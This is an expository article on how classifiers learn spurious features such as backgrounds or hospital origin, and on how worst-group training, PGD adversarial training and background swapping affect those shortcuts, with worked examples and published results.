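# Adversarial and worst-group training against spurious features, and what it costs in large models

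## Spurious features and training against the worst case

Machine-learning models often pick up on features that accompany the right answer in their training data but have nothing to do with it. The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a set of images that a classifier must sort into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 184 show landbirds on water, 56 show waterbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

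A rule that classifies by the background alone, ignoring the bird, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images right, or 95%, and the remaining 240 wrong. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the same rule scores 50%.

The background is a *spurious feature*, which is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the *core feature*, which does determine the label. A *shortcut* is a learnt decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. A *group* is a subset of the data, usually one combination of label and spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A rule that uses only the background has a worst-group accuracy of zero, even though its average accuracy is 95%.

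Two other datasets are used throughout the research. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because 24% of the women are blond compared with 2% of the men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because 76% of the pairs that contain one are contradictions.

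Real networks are less extreme than the background rule, but the gap is large. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on all three datasets in the ordinary way and got these results:

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land: 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men: 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with a negation word: 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

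The results in the right-hand column depend a good deal on tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds with ordinary training, using validation data with known groups to choose the settings and the stopping point. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so small differences between high-scoring methods deserve little weight.

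### Pneumonia and the hospital

Nobody planted the spurious feature that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found in chest X-rays. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label; at the NIH, 1.2% did. Knowing the hospital therefore goes a long way towards the diagnosis. Ranking the images by hospital alone, without looking at any lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

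A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When tested on one hospital at a time, where it could not exploit differences between hospitals, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on each hospital alone.

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by drawing cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varying only where the pneumonia cases came from. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the direction of the change is hard to explain any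 other way.

Networks can tell which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and the evidence suggests that this spurious feature is spread across much of the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital, separate from the pneumonia detectors, and found that on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), repeats a common account that pneumonia detectors rely on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The token showed up in the hospital-naming network, which did not need it, so cropping it out would have left the spurious feature in place.

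COVID-19 detectors had the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected images from a single region to be safer, but they were not.

### Why ordinary training learns shortcuts

Ordinary training minimises the mean loss over the data, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Most papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM; *average-loss training* is the plainer name. Sorting the examples by group shows what the mean does:

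$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L*<sub>g</sub> is the mean loss in group *g*, *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples in that group, and *n* is the total number of examples. Each group's loss is weighted by its share of the examples, so waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight.

Suppose a model could classify images by the background or by the bird. The background rule gets every image right in the two large groups and every image wrong in the two small ones. The bird rule gets 10% wrong in every group, because some birds are hard to tell apart. If the loss is the share of errors, the mean loss is 5% for the background rule and 10% for the bird rule, so training on average loss leads to the background rule.

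That argument is limited, because a large network can learn more than one rule. The networks trained by Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training image in Waterbirds, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. In principle they could have done this by recognising the birds. They did not, and the reason has to do with which feature is easier to learn.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. Each input contains a core feature that agrees perfectly with the label, a spurious feature whose correlation with the label is 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature alone would separate the classes with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion. But the spurious feature's scale is four times as large, so the classifier learns it faster. The trained classifier uses the spurious feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions by their noise. It misclassifies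 new exceptions because their noise is different.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a two-layer neural network. In their set-up, the label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone, while a third bit agrees with the label on most examples. Gradient descent learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Once the model classifies this majority with a comfortable margin, those examples no longer change the weights much, and the two-bit rule stays suppressed. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority, where the third bit disagrees with the label. Without the third bit, this amount of data would be about enough to learn the two-bit rule.

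The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the two-bit rule but also keeps the shortcut. The difference matters for repairing a finished model, because reweighting the features it has already learnt can help only if the core feature is among them.

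Experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) are also consistent with the idea that, in real image data, shortcut features predict the label less well than core features but are more available to the network. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the extra complexity. More data should therefore often help, but not always, because some complex features are unreliable too, and a small dataset can keep a model from learning those.

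### Minimising the worst case

*Worst-case training* replaces the mean with the loss on the hardest case allowed:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The set 𝒬 contains alternative versions of the training data, and ℓ is the loss on an input *x* with label *y*. The inner maximum selects the version on which the current model has the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The method's effect depends on what 𝒬 contains, and researchers have mostly used two choices.

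*Adversarial training* fills 𝒬 with altered inputs. An imagined adversary may add a change δ to each input, provided that its size stays within a *perturbation budget* ε, measured in a stated norm. For images the norm is often the largest change to any single pixel value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its usual form:

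$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum sits inside the average because the adversary chooses a separate change for each input.

*Worst-group training* leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each group counts. The adversary picks weights *q*<sub>g</sub> that are non-negative and add up to one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

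The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) is the standard algorithm for this. In the two-rule example, the background rule now has a loss of 100% and the bird rule still has 10%, so training now selects the bird rule.

Adversarial training and worst-group training each protect only against the cases over which they maximize the loss. Mądry and colleagues state their guarantee for a specified set of attacks: if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model. The usual budgets allow only changes that leave the picture looking the same, so they exclude replacing a lake with a forest, which alters a large share of the pixels by a lot. Worst-group training on the four Waterbirds groups covers that swap,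 but it doesn't protect against a feature that wasn't used to define the groups, such as a photographer's watermark.

Training against one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another that isn't listed. In UrbanCars, a set of composite images, the type of car correlates with two spurious features, the background and an object placed beside the car. *ExMap* (2024) includes a test on these images of a method closely related to worst-group training, in which a model's last layer is retrained on data with equal-sized groups. Retraining against the background alone cut the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds from 8.2 points to 0.3, but raised the accuracy lost on unusual objects from 14.2 points to 29.2. Retraining against both features brought the losses to 4.6 and 5.4 points, respectively.

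Sagawa and colleagues warn that making 𝒬 very broad produces overly pessimistic models, because training then optimizes for implausible cases. Adding spurious features also multiplies the number of groups. Ten features with two values each, combined with two classes, make 2,048 groups. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would then have about two images per group on average.

### When someone else trained the model

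A *foundation model* is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted by others to many tasks. Unlike in the cases so far, the person who wants to repair it is rarely the person who trained it. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, is a typical example. It turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, so a user can classify a picture without further training by checking which of several captions has the vector closest to the picture's.

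Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models of this kind. They point out that such use involves no task-specific correction, so the user gets whatever shortcuts the models learnt. Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, but 0.48 on the worst group of CelebA and 0.05 on the worst group of UrbanCars.

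The training data mattered more. Models trained on one curated set of roughly two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Those averages mix architectures, but comparisons within a single architecture pointed the same way. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) describes CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 as still prone to associating objects with their backgrounds, and it still uses Waterbirds as a test.

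Choosing better pretraining data is open only to whoever does the pretraining. Everyone else works with less, and it helps to separate four levels of access:

| Access | What the practitioner can change | Worst-case training that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Control of pretraining | The data, the objective and all the weights | Both kinds, from the start |
| Open weights | All the weights, once pretraining is over | Both kinds, as further training |
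| Embeddings only | A small model on top of the embeddings | Both kinds for the small model, but with changes to embeddings in place of pixels or words |
| Text in and out | The prompt, and any filter around the model | None on the model itself |

An *embedding* is the vector a model uses internally to represent an input. A practitioner who has only embeddings is working with a *frozen model*, whose weights stay unchanged while a small model is trained on top. In the last-layer retraining that Hill and colleagues study, the network produces the embeddings and a logistic regression is then trained on them. Without access to the weights, a practitioner can't do adversarial training in the usual way, because it uses the weights to compute how the loss responds to each part of the input.

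The X-ray case is a fair guide to the order in which these decisions are made in practice. A hospital first has to identify the worst case it fears. If it worries that pneumonia rates differ between sites, it can define groups by site and diagnosis. If it suspects faint traces of image processing, small changes to the pixels may be the better set to train against. Only then can it estimate how much computing, labeling and tuning the work will take, and how much average accuracy it might lose. Next it has to check what access it has to the model, which may rule out its preferred method, since it can't retrain a model if the vendor returns only a text report. Finally, it has to test the model on X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training, with many more than 39 cases of pneumonia among them.

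## Training on altered inputs: when it removes a shortcut and when it strengthens one

Training on slightly altered X-rays makes a model rely less on faint traces of image processing only if the alterations are strong enough to disrupt the traces. If the alterations are too weak, the training can make the model rely on the traces more.

### The training loop

For a deep network, nobody can compute exactly which allowed change to an input raises the loss the most, so practitioners search for it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard method. For each batch of training images, the loop runs as follows:

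1. Add a random change to each image, within the perturbation budget.
2. Run the model forward and backward to find out how the loss responds to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the nearest allowed change. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
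6. Update the model's weights on the altered images, using the original labels.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value, one step of the search is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta; x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.)

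On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. These settings have barely changed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the same budget and step size with 10 steps, and a budget of 4 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Each step needs an extra pass through the model, and these passes account for most of the method's computation.

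The PGD search finds strong attacks but can't guarantee the strongest one. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that it ended at many different changes, all with nearly the same loss, which suggests that much stronger attacks are rare or hard to reach. Taking a single large step instead requires less computation, but when the attack was allowed large changes, their networks overfitted to the narrow set of images it produced and had no resistance to PGD. Training with the full search lowered their wide network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network got 45.8% right.

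The budget ε limits how much the adversary can change an image, and the norm determines how it can divide that change among the pixels. Under ℓ∞, every pixel value can move by up to ε independently. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of their absolute sizes, so under either one, changing one part of the image leaves less budget for the rest. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows the adversary to shift all of them by about 0.008 or to move nine of them across the full range. Whether the adversary has to divide its budget matters a great deal for spurious features.

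### Fragile features

The best evidence that adversarial training can remove a shortcut comes from work on why small perturbations fool networks at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace this weakness to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that an adversary can easily reverse. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the adversary has made the worst allowed change:

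$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Average-loss training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, since both reduce the loss. In adversarial training, the adversary alters inputs so that non-robust features predict the wrong label, and relying on them raises the loss.

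Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on images like this, with target classes picked at random, got 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would get 10%. To address the possibility that the alterations might also have added faint visible traces of the target class, they built a second version in which every class had one fixed wrong label, so that all the visible evidence pointed to the wrong answer. A new network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

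They also ran the reverse experiment. They started with unrelated images and adjusted each one until an adversarially trained network represented it in the same way as a chosen training image. The new set contained mainly the features that the adversarially trained network used, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way was considerably resistant to attack. When they built the set with a standard network instead, the network trained on it had almost no resistance.

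Some non-robust features are certainly spurious, such as an invisible trace of image processing, but "non-robust" and "spurious" mean different things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Training against those non-robust features removes part of the core feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and involve no feature of the data. A model can therefore become harder to attack without losing any shortcut.

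### Texture and shape

Texture is the best-studied example of a visible feature that networks rely on less after adversarial training. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer image network) assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

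*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the test on three architectures, each with and without adversarial training. On images where a network named either the shape or the texture, the standard networks chose the shape about 25% of the time and the adversarially trained ones about 67%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 22% and 70%. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had reached the same conclusion.

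The shift from texture to shape also appeared on images without texture. Among photographs that both ResNet-50s had classified correctly, the standard network recognised 17% after conversion to pure black and white, while the adversarially trained one recognised 54%. When Chen and colleagues instead destroyed the shape by cutting the photographs into squares and shuffling them, accuracy was 58% for the standard network and 34% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9%, and it made two of the three architectures less accurate on images with noise, blur and similar damage.

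Whether this removes a shortcut depends on the task, because texture can be decent evidence of what an object is, as elephant skin is of an elephant. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training and found that preference for shape doesn't predict how well a model generalises overall. Models with a stronger shape preference were less accurate on ordinary test images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the premise that these networks favour texture.

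More recent work describes the change in terms of spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies across an image. Huang and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail and have less diverse internal features. Chen and colleagues found that individual units switched to smoother and simpler patterns, often from objects to colours and textures. This shift is useful if the spurious feature is a faint high-frequency trace, but less useful if it is a large area of blue water.

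### How the spurious feature gains weight

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. Their theory covers linear regression with target *Y* = ⟨*X*, θ<sub>opt</sub>⟩ + *W*, where the inputs *X* are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the noise *W* has variance σ<sub>w</sub>², and θ<sub>opt</sub> has non-zero weights only on the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about *Y* beyond them.

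Suppose the model has weights θ. A change δ within the budget can shift its prediction by at most ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>, where *q* is the dual of the attack's norm *p*, so that 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. The adversary always shifts the prediction away from the target, which increases the size of the error from |*Y* − ⟨*X*, θ⟩| to |*Y* − ⟨*X*, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>. The errors are Gaussian with some variance σ², so their average absolute size is √(2/π)σ. Squaring the enlarged error and taking the mean gives Theorem 1:

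$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$$

$$\sigma^2 = (\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

The adversarial loss thus combines the model's ordinary error, σ, with the size of its weights. The attack's norm determines how to measure that size, which is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞.

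A small example shows the effect. Take one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The target is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the budget is 0.5. One candidate model uses weights (1, 0), which is the true rule. Another splits the weight equally, (0.5, 0.5). Without an attack, the true rule has a loss of σ² = 0.01. The split rule has 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.06, so ordinary training prefers the true rule. With an attack, the theorem gives:

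| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.060 | 0.220 | 0.323 | 0.505 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, the split rule has the lower loss because its weights have a length of only 0.707. Its loss is 0.363 × 0.06 + (0.798 × 0.245 + 0.5 × 0.707)², or about 0.323. Under the ℓ∞ attack, both rules' weights add up to 1, so splitting them doesn't reduce the attack's effect, and the split rule has the higher loss because it is less accurate.

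Neither of these two candidates is the optimum. Minimising the formula numerically gives weights of about (0.69, 0.25) and a loss of 0.264 for the ℓ2 attack, and weights of about (0.93, 0) and a loss of 0.322 for the ℓ∞ attack. The optimal weight on the spurious feature is therefore positive under the ℓ2 attack and zero under the ℓ∞ attack.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. If the model looks only at the core features, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary uses its whole perturbation budget on them and leaves the spurious features untouched, which makes the spurious features worth using even though they are less accurate. An ℓ∞ adversary has no such trade-off, because it can alter every feature by the full amount at once.

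The protection under ℓ∞ disappears if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the spurious feature in the example is multiplied by three, the split rule needs a weight of only 0.167 on it to make the same predictions. The weights then add up to 0.667, and the loss under the ℓ∞ attack drops from 0.505 to 0.301, below the true rule's 0.340. A budget of 0.5 now shifts the spurious feature by a sixth of its standard deviation, compared with half for the core feature. The split rule's loss falls below the true rule's at a factor of about 2.1. The optimal rule already starts to use the spurious feature at a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because beyond that point a little weight on the spurious feature reduces the error more than the same weight on the core feature does.

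### Tests on image networks

To see whether real networks behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with standard versions of the same architectures. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with five budgets for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The most direct test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another image of the same class, and the other takes it from a random class. The *background gap* is the accuracy a model loses between the first version and the second. The gap was larger than the standard model's for 9 of the 10 ℓ2 models and 5 of the 10 ℓ∞ models. When the backgrounds came from random classes, the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its same-class accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the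 standard ResNet-50.

On Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a final linear layer. The accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than the standard model's for all the ℓ2 models and 60% of the ℓ∞ models, and it generally grew with the perturbation budget.

A general loss of accuracy could explain part of this. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget scored 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the standard version, and *Corner Cases* (2025) notes earlier findings that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues tested this explanation on two other image sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage to the whole picture but leaves objects with their usual backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. All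 the models kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller share on ObjectNet. A general loss of accuracy should have lowered both shares, so this is good evidence of greater reliance on spurious features, although the changes in rotation and viewpoint may explain some of the difference on ObjectNet.

The role of scale is harder to confirm. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much each hurt performance. On a task with ten classes, adversarial training under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ made the networks relatively less sensitive to the object. On ImageNet's full thousand classes, this happened only under ℓ2. They suggest that with a thousand classes, many of them similar, a smaller change is enough to make a background fit the wrong class. If so, backgrounds have a smaller scale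 there, and an ℓ∞ adversary can disrupt them. This explanation fits the theory, but it's a conjecture, and nobody has a direct way to measure the scale of a background.

A network can resist attack because it relies on a shortcut, so resistance does not show that the shortcut has gone. In a further experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that mostly matched their class, and trained networks on them in the ordinary way. When the test images kept the same tints, networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large as the gain without an attack.

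It is unclear how far these results extend. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of backgrounds but not of an object's colour, for example. It also assumes that ordinary training with unlimited data finds the true rule and ignores the spurious features completely, so reliance on them can only increase. Adversarial training is usually meant to weaken a shortcut the model already has, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

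Reliance on backgrounds fell in some tests. Results from ten wider ResNet-50s and five pairs of other networks mostly matched the original findings, but a few of the wider networks trained under ℓ∞ had smaller background gaps than the standard one. Their lower accuracy may explain some of the difference, since they had less accuracy to lose, but Moayeri and colleagues do not explain the rest.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation. They study linear classifiers that use the spurious feature after ordinary training, varying how often that feature agrees with the label and how easily each feature separates the two classes. To keep the mathematics manageable, they perturb the data once, against a trained classifier, and then train a second classifier on the result. When the spurious feature almost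 always agrees with the label and separates the classes more easily than the core feature, perturbations under either norm increase reliance on it. Small ℓ∞ perturbations reduce that reliance when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature separates the classes more easily. Training with fresh perturbations at every step gave matching results.

This agrees with the point about scale, because if the noise is held fixed, a feature that separates the classes more easily has clusters that are further apart, and the adversary needs a larger change to move an example from one to the other. However, Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data with two features, and they say that separability is hard to measure in real images.

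The image networks are also dated. All are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with three PGD steps per update, and most of the tests concern backgrounds. Huang and colleagues now use up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and start their ImageNet training from strong pretrained models, including transformers. They mainly report accuracy with and without attack, so the background effect could be larger or smaller in such models. The data may matter more than the training method, as work cited in *Corner Cases* found for spurious features in general.

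### Choosing the budget

The evidence indicates that training on small perturbations removes a shortcut only if the perturbation budget is large enough to break the spurious feature. If perturbations within that budget weaken the core feature but leave the spurious one intact, training on them is likely to strengthen the shortcut.

The usual perturbation budgets are far too small to allow a change of background. If a new background changes half of the values in a 224-pixel image by 0.2 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 55. The largest ℓ2 budget that Moayeri and colleagues tested was 5. Under ℓ∞, the size is 0.2, compared with a largest budget of about 0.03. A small perturbation can still confuse a standard network about the background by disrupting fine details that the network uses. But broad areas of colour remain, and a network can learn to rely on those.

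Raising the perturbation budget enough to obscure the backgrounds doesn't solve the problem, because it obscures the birds too. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change every pixel value by more than half the pixel range can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

Researchers can check a perturbation budget before the full training run by adversarially training a classifier at that budget to predict the spurious feature itself, such as the hospital or the background. If the classifier still works under attack, the spurious feature remains usable at that budget. The classifier has to be adversarially trained because a standard one would probably fail under attack even if many more robust cues remained. Researchers can then repeat the test for the true label, and the budget is promising if the label can still be predicted under attack but the spurious feature can't.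 This check follows from the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues but isn't an established protocol, and a failure to learn could also mean that the classifier was too small or the training too short.

In the hospital example, faint processing traces might well fail this check at a perturbation budget that leaves pneumonia visible, but differences in how the two sites position patients probably wouldn't.

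### Editing the spurious feature itself

If no small perturbation can break the spurious feature, the alternative is to edit the feature directly. The ball of small changes gives way to a set of edits *B*, such as all available backgrounds:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{b \in B}\; \ell\big(\theta;\, \mathrm{edit}(x,b),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Most methods choose the edits at random instead of searching for the worst one, which replaces the maximum with an average. This is often enough, because if the background varies independently of the bird, it no longer predicts the label, and relying on it no longer reduces the loss.

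Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and train a classifier on the results in the ordinary way. To separate each bird from its background, they train a small network on 287 Waterbirds images in which people had marked which patches belonged to the bird. A second network fills the hole that the bird leaves. They don't need to know which backgrounds show water, because it's enough to draw half of the backgrounds from images of waterbirds and half from images of landbirds.

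They tested the method on the full Waterbirds training set and again after removing all 240 images of birds on unusual backgrounds. In the second case, the bird and the background agree in every training image, so the data give no clue as to which one matters. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Full training set | Without the 240 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
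| Average-loss training with heavy generic augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO (worst-group training) | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Automated background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Background swapping is the only method in the table that still works without the unusual images. Reweighting groups can't help when the groups that matter are empty, but background swapping can use the marked patches, which identify the part of the image that is the bird. Ready-made foundation models didn't avoid the problem either. CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group without further training, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% even when prompted to ignore the background.

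Waterbirds is a favourable test for this method, since its test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer report that it also gave the best results on Spawrious, whose images come from an image generator, so the advantage isn't confined to composites. The quality of the filling made little difference, and scrambling the pixels worked nearly as well. The method requires an object that can be cut out. The chest X-rays don't meet this requirement, because clues to the hospital were spread across most of the image.

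For features that are harder to separate, researchers use *counterfactual edits*, which change an image just enough to alter one property or a classifier's decision and keep the image realistic. *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (2024) generates such images from altered captions, uses them to find a classifier's weaknesses, and then fine-tunes the classifier on a small set of these images.

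Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the mislabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues using counterfactual edits to Waterbirds images. They altered each image towards a randomly chosen class and labelled it as that class. The edits had to change few pixels and make the image plausible for its new class. A network trained on these images reached 76.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65.0% for training on the original images and between 56.6% and 61.7% for training on mislabelled PGD perturbations.

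The comparison suggests that plausible edits contain more of the bird and less of the background than PGD perturbations do. Training on these edits is less impressive as a way to repair a model. Sadiku and colleagues tried two datasets and report a gain over standard training only on Waterbirds, where Idrissi and colleagues did better with ordinary training and careful tuning. The PGD figures don't show how well adversarial training works, because adversarial training keeps the correct labels.

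The main danger with generated edits is that the generator may have shortcuts of its own. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), text-guided image editors rely on correlations in their training data, so even a minor edit can cause unwanted changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast methods change a person's gender along with their hair colour, a problem that applies directly to CelebA. Training on such images would preserve the correlation that the edits are meant to break.

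The classifier that guides the edits can cause the same problem. If it relies on a spurious feature, the easiest way to change its decision is to alter that feature, and the edited image then gets a new label because the spurious feature changed. *DeCoDEx* (2024) addresses this in medical images by using a detector for the spurious feature to steer the generator away from altering it. This requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, and if there are several, the detector may protect only some of them from being altered.

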